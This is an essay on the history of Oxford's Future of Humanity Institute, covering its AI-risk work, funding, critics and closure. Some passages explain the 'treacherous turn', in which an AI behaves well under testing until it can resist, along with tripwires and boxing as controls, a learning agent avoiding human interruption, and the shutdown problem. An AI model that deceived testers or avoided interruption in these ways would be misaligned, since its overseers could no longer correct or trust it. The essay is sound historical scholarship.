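FHI paid Bostrom a salary, required no teaching and gave him about five years to write. Yudkowsky had similar freedom at the Singularity Institute, so time alone does not explain why Bostrom produced the standard book on AI risk. Bostrom also had long practice in writing for academics, and colleagues trained in several disciplines read his drafts.

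Much of the argument was already in Bostrom's 2012 paper and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. One thing Bostrom added was a simple way to think about speed:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve the system further. At first people supply the effort. Later the system may do most of the work itself, so the effort grows with its intelligence, *I*. If the effort is *cI*, where *c* is a constant, the way its intelligence grows depends on recalcitrance.

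| Recalcitrance (*k* is a constant) | Rate of improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to intelligence: *kI* | *c/k* | Steady growth |
| Stays the same: *k* | *cI/k* | Exponential growth, doubling at regular intervals |
| Falls as intelligence rises: *k/I* | *cI²/k* | Each doubling takes half as long as the one before |

Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive. Thorstad later objected that ideas get harder to find, which in Bostrom's equation means that recalcitrance rises. The equation shows that they disagree about recalcitrance, but it cannot settle who is right.

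Bostrom also described a problem with testing that he called the "treacherous turn". A weak machine with bad goals has a reason to behave well, because people would otherwise switch it off or change it. That reason disappears once the machine is strong enough to resist. If a machine is clever enough to understand that it is being tested, good behaviour in the test is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave later.

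Bostrom divided the possible safeguards into two groups. People can limit a machine's abilities, for instance by isolating it or installing tripwires that shut it down. They can also try to shape its goals, for instance by making them modest or by having the machine work out what people would value if they knew more and thought more clearly. Yudkowsky had proposed a version of that last idea. Bostrom found weaknesses in every method, and he wrote in the preface that many of the book's points were probably wrong.

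The book reached the New York Times bestseller list. Ough reports that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly and that Sam Altman, who had just taken over the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. Derek Parfit reportedly thought it an important work, though he knew Bostrom, who had once been his lodger. Ough attributes the book's success partly to Bostrom's storytelling. It opens with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl's egg to raise an owl that will help them, without first asking how to tame one.

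### Doubts among AI researchers

Many people who worked on AI remained unconvinced despite the praise from technology founders. Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, director of the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the main American AI society for *MIT Technology Review*. Of the 80 who replied, 92.5 per cent thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never arrive.

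Etzioni also objected to the survey data behind the book's forecasts. Müller and Bostrom had surveyed four groups, whose median estimate for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI was 2040. Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended the AGI meetings in Oxford in December 2012. People who go to a conference on general AI are more likely than most researchers to expect it.

Russell and Allan Dafoe, who joined FHI soon afterwards, replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked only about timing. A researcher can think superintelligence is 30 years away and still think it dangerous. This is a good reply because Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving early.

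Sandberg writes that AI practitioners doubted whether there was "any real science to AI safety", and that FHI's members responded by taking part in AI conferences and publishing there. One result was a 2016 paper on interruptible agents by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. They imagined a robot that earns a small reward for sorting boxes in a warehouse and a larger one for fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot and carries it in. The robot may then learn to expect less reward from going outside and stay indoors even in good weather. A more capable system might learn to avoid the person.

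Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods update the estimated value of an action in slightly different ways:

- Q-learning: reward + *γ* × value of the *best* next action
- Sarsa: reward + *γ* × value of the next action *actually taken*

Here *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Sarsa includes the forced return indoors in its estimate, so the interruption distorts what the robot learns. Q-learning uses only the value of the best available action, so in the long run the interruption doesn't affect what the robot learns. Orseau and Armstrong proved this under certain conditions and showed how to fix Sarsa.

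A machine learning referee could check every step of the result, which nobody could do for a forecast of superintelligence. It was also far narrower than the fear that prompted it, since it concerns simple systems that learn by trial and error, not a machine that can reason about its off switch. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar bios* (2017) describes Armstrong presenting other work, on how machines could learn human values, at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. At such venues a place in Oxford's philosophy faculty carried little weight, and FHI had to earn its standing again by that field's standards.

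### Cambridge, the United Nations and the European grant

Philosopher Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Rees had written the foreword to FHI's 2008 book. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, did much to set up the centre and became its first executive director.

These personal links show that FHI helped to create the centre. They are weaker evidence that Oxford's name helped, because Cambridge is just as prestigious. But a strange institute is easier to propose when a rival university already has one. A former member quoted by Sandberg lists "legitimization" among the things FHI gave to others, along with proof that such an organisation could exist.

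It is harder to tell how much academic standing contributed to Bostrom's talk at the United Nations on 7 October 2015. Sandberg describes an invitation to address the General Assembly, while Ough describes a briefing to a committee, which is probably more exact. Neither explains who proposed him. His book on the same subject had come out fifteen months earlier and was probably the immediate reason. His Oxford professorship must have made him an easier choice for diplomats, though nobody has recorded that it did.

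The European Research Council (ERC) grant has the clearest connection to the university. In August 2015 Bostrom won €2 million under the council's Advanced Grant scheme, which the Future of Humanity Institute described as "widely considered to be the most prestigious" of the council's grants. The scheme funds established researchers through a host institution in Europe, so a Californian charity without academic posts could not have applied. CORDIS lists the host institution for Bostrom's grant as being in Oxford.

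The proposal was also in a form that academics could assess. According to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015), Bostrom wanted to replace the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back from a possibly disastrous technology until science has settled the doubts. He thought the research needed to settle the doubts can itself be dangerous, as with experiments in altering the climate. He also thought the principle ignores uncertainty about ethics, such as how much we owe to future generations, which can matter more than the remaining scientific questions.

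The team planned to combine voting theory with work on moral uncertainty and test the resulting principles on three cases: geoengineering, biotechnology that could be misused, and "automation and machine intelligence". The papers listed in CORDIS's *Uncertainty and Precaution* include one on dangerous information in biotechnology and Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which argues that some future invention might devastate civilisation unless countries learn to coordinate. The grant thus supported FHI's general programme more than the AI case.

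### Open Philanthropy's stated reasons

FHI's largest funder from 2017 was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who had criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012, helped to found Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy (2017) did not list Oxford's reputation among its reasons for a grant of £1,620,452.

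Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, thought Bostrom was an unusually original thinker and *Superintelligence* was the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far. He praised the staff's breadth, their philosophical sophistication and their sympathy with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He also valued FHI's technical collaboration with DeepMind. He and his colleagues knew of no other group with a comparable record on the strategic questions.

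He was also concerned that FHI's junior researchers had little supervision and that much of its best work came from Bostrom, whose own research already had funding. He considered FHI's competence in machine learning "somewhat limited" and thought this might reduce its credibility on the subject, a doubt the Oxford name had evidently not removed.

FHI's staff reviewed the funder's page before publication, and the page may not mention everything that influenced the funder. But Beckstead had little need to infer FHI's quality from its Oxford affiliation, because he had worked at FHI and, according to Sandberg's bibliography, co-authored two of its reports in 2014.

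The same funder's grants to MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, are a rough test of how much a university affiliation mattered. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI, a charity with no university, $3.75 million over three years, compared with about $2 million for FHI's general support. A year earlier it had given MIRI only $500,000, because it had strong reservations about MIRI's research and found its technical quality hard to judge. MIRI seems to have had to overcome more doubt than FHI, though the doubts were about its research and not its lack of an affiliation.

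Oxford mattered more to what FHI could do with the money. In 2017 FHI still got most of its funds from academic grants, which arrive irregularly and come with fixed purposes. It put £1 million of the new grant into reserves, which it said would let it hire more flexibly. The next award, in 2018, was for up to £13,428,434 over three years, about three times the total main funding Sandberg counts up to 2016. Open Philanthropy made part of it conditional on successful hiring, and FHI never spent much of it.

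The donation was the largest in the philosophy faculty's history, according to the Oxford Martin School. It was to fund a programme for early-career researchers and the studies of up to eight Oxford graduate students. Only a university can award a doctorate, so the graduate funding depended directly on FHI's affiliation with Oxford. In the announcement, Beckstead again mentioned FHI's contributions to the study of AI risk and the chance to bring talented people into the field, but not Oxford's standing.

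### Other explanations

FHI's influence grew at the same time as several other things that could explain it. Citation totals do little to separate these possible causes, because the book, the funding and AI itself all advanced together after 2014, and a citation does not show why someone read a book. The order of events is more useful for telling them apart.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Bostrom starts his book |
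| January 2011 | FHI holds its first AI conference and begins to make AI its main subject |
| Autumn 2012 | A deep neural network wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| May–June 2014 | Stephen Hawking and three co-authors warn about AI in *The Independent*; Musk does so on television |
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* appears |
| August 2014 | Musk recommends the book on Twitter |
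| January 2015 | Musk gives $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI safety; Gates says he is concerned about superintelligence |
| August–October 2015 | Bostrom wins the ERC grant and speaks at the UN |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy announces its grant for general support |

FHI turned to AI before the ImageNet result, so deep learning did not cause that change. But it probably explains much of the audience for FHI's work on AI. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) examined thirty years of New York Times articles and found that discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009, five years before *Superintelligence* came out. It also found that worries about losing control of AI had grown in recent years, which the book may have encouraged. By the time the book appeared, readers had also seen Google pay hundreds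 of millions of dollars for DeepMind, which wanted to build general AI.

The 2008 volume came from the same institute and press as *Superintelligence*, and its AI chapter made the same central argument, but it drew only a handful of reviews. Oxford's name therefore cannot explain why *Superintelligence* received more attention in 2014, although both books may have needed it. In early 2014 Armstrong, who also worked at FHI, published *Smarter Than Us*, a short popular book on the same danger, through MIRI. Few people outside the field noticed it. *Superintelligence* was much longer and more thorough, so the comparison does not isolate the publisher's effect, but it does suggest that an FHI post was not enough to attract readers.

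Musk and Gates brought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to people who would never have seen a review in a philosophy journal. But Musk had already invested in DeepMind, partly to keep an eye on it, and was warning of the danger a month before the book came out, so it gave him something to recommend more than a reason to worry. Hawking's article also preceded the book. He wrote it with Russell and two of FHI's earlier academic contacts, Max Tegmark, who had written the 2005 *Nature* paper with Bostrom, and Frank Wilczek, who had contributed to the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The article named four small institutes doing serious research on the problem: FHI, the Cambridge centre, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. MIRI, an independent charity, got the same mention as the two university centres.

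Open Philanthropy's large grants explain how FHI grew to about 40 staff, but they came too late to explain the book, the UN talk or the ERC grant. Musk's money came earlier. The Future of Life Institute distributed it through a competition, and FHI's researchers won $1.8 million in the first round, in 2015. Sandberg dates the rise in FHI's funding to the success of *Superintelligence*.

Oxford's contribution is clearest before 2014, when it gave Bostrom a post, colleagues, meeting rooms and a press for a subject that had few other backers. After that he was famous, and his fame explains the later invitations and gifts at least as well as his Oxford post does.

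### The charge of a closed network

Some critics argue that a small group of like-minded people, backed by the same few funders, presented a movement's beliefs as neutral scholarship, and that the names of prestigious universities made this harder to notice.

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre when they wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021), which argued that the study of extinction had become tied to a "techno-utopian approach". By this they meant a combination of transhumanism, utilitarianism that adds up well-being across all possible people, and the view that the far future matters most. Bostrom's definition of existential risk, for example, includes the loss of humanity's "potential", and what that potential is depends on what one hopes humanity will become. They thought it undemocratic for a small, unrepresentative group to decide this for everyone. When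 they released the paper, they wrote that some readers had urged them not to publish, partly for fear of losing funding.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres went further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres traced these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. They argued that the same beliefs drive both the people racing to build general AI and the people warning about it, and that the same billionaires often fund both. They also objected on engineering grounds that nobody can test a system for safety if it has no defined purpose, and said developers should build systems for specific tasks instead.

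Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) focused more on how the group produces knowledge. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* describes a community that sustains itself through web forums and careers advice, forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. Each activity recruits people and produces claims that the other activities rely on. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy groups, and bring the shared assumptions with them.

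FHI's record fits parts of this description. It polled attendees of its own conferences, and Bostrom used results from such polls in his book. Beckstead assessed grants to an institute where he had worked. Tallinn supported the Singularity Institute and co-founded the Cambridge centre. Ough's retrospective on FHI appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine funded by Open Philanthropy, as he disclosed.

The charge of common funding is much weaker for the years when the claim gained academic standing. Until 2016, most of the money Sandberg counts came from the Oxford Martin School. The ERC, a public body with no connection to effective altruism, gave its grant in 2015. The charge fits FHI much better after 2017, when one foundation became its most important backer.

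FHI was also less uniform than the critics suggest. Cremer was on its staff, and in 2019 FHI published Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which argued that many uses of advanced AI have little need for a single agent with its own goals, and that a collection of specialised services could provide most of the benefits with fewer dangers. This is close to Gebru and Torres's advice, although Drexler expected such services to become superintelligent. The critics could fairly answer that people can disagree about how to handle superintelligence and still agree on making it a priority.

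To the charge about values, a defender can say that nobody has to be a transhumanist to object to everyone dying. That reply supports worrying about extinction in general, but it does not show that AI deserves more attention than nuclear war or disease. The assumptions Cremer and Kemp questioned can affect that judgment. Gebru and Torres's history is well founded about Bostrom and Sandberg, who never hid that they came from the transhumanist movement. The link to eugenics is more disputed, and in either case an argument's origin does not make it false.

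The best reply to Ahmed and colleagues would be evidence from people outside the network, and FHI helped to gather some. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied, about a fifth of those asked. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most respondents did not share Bostrom's priorities, but few put the risk at zero. FHI's researchers wrote the questions, but they had not chosen the respondents for their interest in the subject.

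## What the affiliation cost, and the closure

By 2018 FHI had a famous director, a bestselling book and the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. It was still a unit of that faculty, which employed its staff and held its money. This arrangement had helped make the institute credible to outsiders, but over the next six years it also became the means of closing FHI.

### Two measures of good work

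Niel Bowerman told Ough that the faculty valued much-cited journal papers, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The difference grew from 2017, when FHI's main funder shared its aims and attached fewer conditions, which let its researchers spend more time on policy advice, reports and discussion.

In 2019, FHI's staff held a brainstorming session on what might destroy the institute, adding suggestions to a shared document and voting on them. According to Ough, many people predicted some version of "administrative headwinds", and some mentioned a hiring freeze. Somebody also warned that too much of FHI's research ended up in private Google documents and had little effect outside. This suggestion got ten votes, and the most popular got fifteen. The faculty judged people by their publications, so it could hardly give credit for research kept in private documents.

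The two measures overlapped, and Oxford had been glad to submit FHI's work to the national research assessment. But the faculty also needed people to teach, and FHI's researchers had no teaching duties. Bostrom told Ough that the faculty thought in terms of replacing a specialist in ancient philosophy with another when the first retired after forty years, whereas FHI wanted to change subjects as the world changed. This is a caricature by one party to a dispute, but goodwill alone could not have removed the difference it describes.

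### Rules on hiring and money

One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. Sandberg writes that FHI needed that much work to get one small grant paid into its account within the faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. At five minutes an email, that comes to nearly 26 hours. The count doesn't show who caused the delay, since an incomplete form can lead to as many emails as a slow office.

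Hiring was a bigger problem. Sandberg writes that senior people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty were "nearly impossible" to appoint, which was awkward because FHI came to employ more non-philosophers than philosophers. He says the demand for a conventional academic career also worked against minorities and in some cases practically prevented FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. New staff also had to fit Oxford's pay scales, however much money a donor had given. FHI relied on people who would accept this, such as a Yale law graduate who, Bostrom recalled, began as an unpaid volunteer doing office chores.

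The clearest example of lost work dates from the pandemic. FHI researchers set up a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19 and reached 10,000 users a day. Its leader, Jan Kulveit, wanted to provide longer-range forecasts for the whole world and warn people about a possible second wave. He told Ough that the forecasters already had some idea of what was coming. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but accepting the money would have been too difficult for the university, partly because the project wanted to hire outside software engineers. The expansion never happened, and nobody can know whether governments would have acted on the forecasts.

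FHI's growth made all this harder. At its peak it had around 40 staff, plus interns and visitors, with desks squeezed into every available space in Littlegate House. The faculty's administrators, who had once dealt with a director and three researchers, now had about ten times as many people to look after. Ough writes that FHI had become larger than the faculty, although he doesn't say how he counted. Sandberg admits that FHI kept its informal early structure for too long and "somewhat failed" to replace it gracefully.

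### FHI's own part in the trouble

University officials also criticized FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. Someone at FHI bought a SIM card for a guest and did not cancel it afterwards, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. These lapses were trivial, but together they gave FHI a reputation for being difficult.

Some former staff thought FHI had brought much of this on itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he arrived in 2011, he recalled, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him once a month to go through FHI's plans, and found that nearly everything FHI wanted was possible if it followed the right process. He acknowledged that relations may have been too bad for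 this to work in later years. Ó hÉigeartaigh had left for Cambridge on good terms, and he praised Bostrom's intellectual independence while criticising how Bostrom dealt with the university.

In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's two-year training programme for young researchers, resigned in a letter to Bostrom that he shared with colleagues. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he delegated poorly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, against Cotton-Barratt's wishes. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meaning but told Ough that it had "set us back administratively by about a year".

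Carla Zoe Cremer, by then one of FHI's public critics, told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness was useful in a philosopher but bad in the head of an institute that had to survive politically. Sandberg, who was much more loyal, partly agreed. He lists "university politics and sociality" among the things FHI invested too little in, and says it sometimes made serious mistakes because it misjudged how other parts of the university would receive a message.

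### The freeze and the departures

In late 2020 FHI lost permission to hire or raise money. In its closing statement, which 404 Media quoted, FHI blamed the Faculty of Philosophy for the freeze, while Ough attributes the ban on hiring to the university. Every former member of staff he interviewed believed that these measures were meant to throttle FHI. A less hostile explanation is that the faculty could not cope with the work. Sandberg cites "limited faculty administrative capacity for hiring" as a reason FHI left much of its 2018 grant unspent. Both explanations could be true, since an overworked faculty has little reason to make a special effort for an institute it finds troublesome.

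FHI's short contracts made the freeze more damaging. Once FHI could not replace anyone, it shrank every time a contract ended, even though it had money. The university sometimes allowed exceptions, but by June 2022 FHI had only as many staff as in 2017.

FHI's largest single loss came in 2021, when its AI governance team left Oxford to become an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Allan Dafoe had joined in 2017 to set up the programme, which studied how governments, companies and other institutions should manage AI, and it had grown into FHI's biggest team. Sandberg writes that the team wanted to "escape bureaucratic restrictions" and that it has had great success since. The Singularity Institute had shown two decades earlier that people could work on AI risk without a university, but GovAI began in a stronger position because its researchers had built track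 records at Oxford.

FHI also asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. FHI's staff told Ough that the request was poorly received. A donor's support had helped FHI get into Oxford in 2005, but it did not give FHI control over how the university ran itself.

In 2021 FHI moved to the edge of the city, into Trajan House, which it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities. The charities had a nap room that university employees were not allowed to use. The move made it easier to work with people who shared FHI's aims, but took FHI further from the philosophers whose support it needed.

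Tanya Singh, who ran much of FHI's administration and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022, and the faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator. That year FHI also lost the ability to update its own website. Some of its staff travelled that summer to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give away large sums to protect the long-term future. His business collapsed that autumn, leaving many people defrauded. The scandal damaged the reputation of effective altruism and of FHI, which now shared a building with the movement.

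### The 1996 email

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to the Extropian mailing list in 1996, when he was 23, together with an apology. Émile Torres had found the email, and Bostrom had heard it was about to become public. In it he defended blunt speech, giving as an example the claim that black people are less intelligent than white people, which he said he believed. He also wrote out a racial slur to show how he expected most people to hear such a sentence. By his own account, he had apologised within a day of sending the email.

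In the 2023 apology Bostrom wrote, "I completely repudiate this disgusting email." He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity. He also said he was not an expert on whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Many readers thought this left open the claim he was apologising for. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American nonprofit critical of human genetic enhancement, accused him in its article *End of the Future of Humanity* of trying to "slide away" from the email and of apparently still believing what he had written. The article also rejected Sandberg's defence that standards of offensiveness change over time. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, and Torres treated the email as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism.

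The university suspended Bostrom while it and the faculty investigated, and barred him from contacting colleagues or working for FHI. His staff asked what would happen to them, but Ough heard that officials would not discuss FHI with anyone except Bostrom, its director. In August 2023 a representative told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He then returned to work.

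Bostrom had sent the email to the mailing list where people had discussed superintelligence before any university took an interest. Oxford's name had helped readers take his ideas seriously despite where they came from. Once he was a well-known Oxford professor, his old postings also attracted far more attention than an obscure graduate student's would have. The university had to answer for them, although it had not employed him when he wrote them.

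### The closure and the reasons given

FHI's senior staff looked for a way to keep the institute open. They considered leaving the university, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or letting Bostrom direct the research while a chief executive ran the institute. They also discussed moving to the physics faculty. FHI's staff suspected the philosophers of sabotaging this plan, but Ough reports no evidence beyond the suspicion.

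In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned that FHI was closing when a university IT worker interrupted him at his desk in March 2024 and said he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Oxford explained the decision only in general terms. It said it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so, and that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue the work. It praised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field". Ough sent detailed questions and received the same statement, and the chair of the philosophy faculty declined to comment. Oxford has not contradicted Bostrom, who says the university told him privately that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI and, when he asked,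 that the email had not influenced the decision.

Bostrom blamed pressure from the faculty. In a statement quoted by the Oxford Times, he said that "a pressure to conform" had begun to bear down on FHI and that it had suffered "a death by bureaucracy". He told Ough that he wished he had closed it himself in 2019 or 2020. An academic with links to the faculty likened FHI to an elite military unit "killed by paperwork". Toby Ord, who had worked at FHI since its early years, was less partisan. In a speech to colleagues in an Oxford pub, he said that FHI's death had been "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough.

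The order of events supports Ord to some extent. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email can't explain it. By the time the scandal broke, FHI had lost its largest team, its chief administrator and many of its young researchers. The suspension then left it without a director for months when it most needed someone to negotiate. This may have made a rescue less likely even if the email played no part in the formal decision. Almost all the detailed testimony comes from people who worked at FHI, and the faculty's side is known mainly from the complaints those people remember.

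### Why they stayed

FHI could have left Oxford by following GovAI's example, and by 2021 the main funder could judge the work without relying on the university's name. But Ough reports that staff were reluctant to give up the association.

Some people were personally attached to Oxford. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), written on the day he handed in his laptop, Sandberg recalls that soon after arriving he realised Oxford was "my kind of place" and wanted to stay when the project ended. He had expected to be there for a few years and stayed for about eighteen.

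Bostrom gave a reason closer to credibility in "FHI at Oxford", a 2018 poem that Sandberg reprints. He complains of a "thousand meetings, thousand emails, thousand rules", but also pictures FHI's researchers as superheroes whose costumes blend in with academic gowns, and whose oddities are "shielded from ridicule" in a place where people still wear mortar boards. People expect an ancient university to contain eccentrics, so they could take FHI's for scholars. Outside Oxford, the same researchers discussing hostile machines and interstellar war might have looked more like the Extropians.

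FHI also had practical reasons to stay affiliated, since its doctoral scholarships and some of its grants depended on having a university host. Bostrom had less to lose by leaving, because he was famous and had outside supporters. He later told Ough that he had had his "fill of academia" and was enjoying being a free man.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), in the same faculty as FHI, opened in 2018 to study how people can do the most good. It shared several of FHI's interests, including the long-term future and extinction. Vivalt writes in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that the philosopher Hilary Greaves built GPI in its first years into a community of academics in philosophy and economics. Ough calls it less zany than FHI and "more academically legible". A former FHI employee reported that GPI kept hiring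 after FHI had to stop.

Colleagues could easily recognise the publications of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) as scholarship. The institute's *History of GPI* lists five books connected with it, four of them from Oxford University Press, and articles by staff, affiliates and other contributors in leading journals such as *Ethics*, *The Journal of Philosophy* and the *American Economic Review*. Young economists trained there went on to places such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT.

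GPI's members also wrote about AI risk. David Thorstad's paper argued against the idea of a rapid intelligence explosion. Adam Bales's "AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment" appeared in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2024. Elliott Thornley's "The Shutdown Problem", published in *Philosophical Studies* the same year, presented decision theorists with the puzzle of how to keep an AI system willing to be switched off. FHI's researchers had worked on similar problems since 2010, and Thornley put them to specialists in the field's own terms.

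GPI also gave room to critics of FHI's ideas. One of Thorstad's papers challenged the claim that reducing existential risk has "astronomical value", and the title of Teruji Thomas's working paper, "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow", refers to an effect that FHI's researchers had named in 2010. Academics in other fields know how to assess an institute whose members publish objections to one another's work.

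The comparison suggests that the faculty could tolerate research on extinction, and even on AI takeover, if it took a familiar form. It also weakens the claim that Oxford's rules made an interdisciplinary institute impossible. Eva Vivalt, who succeeded Greaves, was an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, while Sandberg had found it almost impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy. But GPI never had FHI's size, fame or history of quarrels, and philosophy has older and better established ties to economics than to research on future technology.

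Although GPI's work was recognisably academic, the institute closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI. Ough's book had still described it that year as an institute that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. GPI gave no reason on its history page, saying only that a community of interested researchers would continue many threads of its work. We don't know whether money, staff or the university's wishes decided the matter, so we can't count the closure as evidence that Oxford had turned against the subject.

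### Where the work went

By 2025, FHI's former members and their research topics were spread across several kinds of organisation. The table combines Ough's account with institutions mentioned earlier.

| Kind of home | Examples |
|---|---|
| Universities | The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge; the Human-Centered AI Lab, which Oxford announced for its philosophy faculty within four months of closing FHI |
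| Independent nonprofits | GovAI; Forethought, an Oxford group outside the university, where Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill study the transition to superintelligent AI; the Mimir Center in Stockholm, which Sandberg joined |
| Companies | Anthropic, where Jan Leike works on making AI systems do what people intend; Stuart Armstrong's start-up, which is trying to build safe AI |
| Governments | Agencies concerned with AI that employ former FHI staff |

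Ough thought the new Oxford lab sounded like a replacement for FHI with an entirely different staff and more respect for classical philosophy. So Oxford was still pursuing large questions about AI, but it no longer employed the group that first raised them there. In 2026, companies, nonprofits and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute do much of the testing of advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. Few university groups have comparable access to the systems.

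No one has tested whether a university affiliation still makes writing about AI risk more credible. The experiment on computer science reviewers suggests that a researcher who moved from FHI to a leading AI company lost no credibility with such reviewers. GovAI's success is weaker evidence, because readers already knew many of its people from Oxford.

Universities still have advantages for people who don't yet have a reputation. Forethought can employ established philosophers, but it can't award a doctorate. A university also has less direct commercial interest in AI than a company that sells it. Researchers at such a company may know more about the danger, but readers have reason to ask whether the company's interests affect what its researchers publish. Donors can raise similar doubts. When FHI closed, the Guardian's headline called Bostrom an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher", based on what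 Ough describes as a single donation.

The Oxford affiliation seems to do little to settle opinion of FHI's research among people who know it. Seth Baum, who had reviewed the 2008 book, told Ough that FHI had backed up its fame with significant research, and compared it favourably with well-known writers who discuss humanity's fate without specialising in it. Cremer, who had worked at FHI, thought that a good part of its output was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to people's understanding of global risk.
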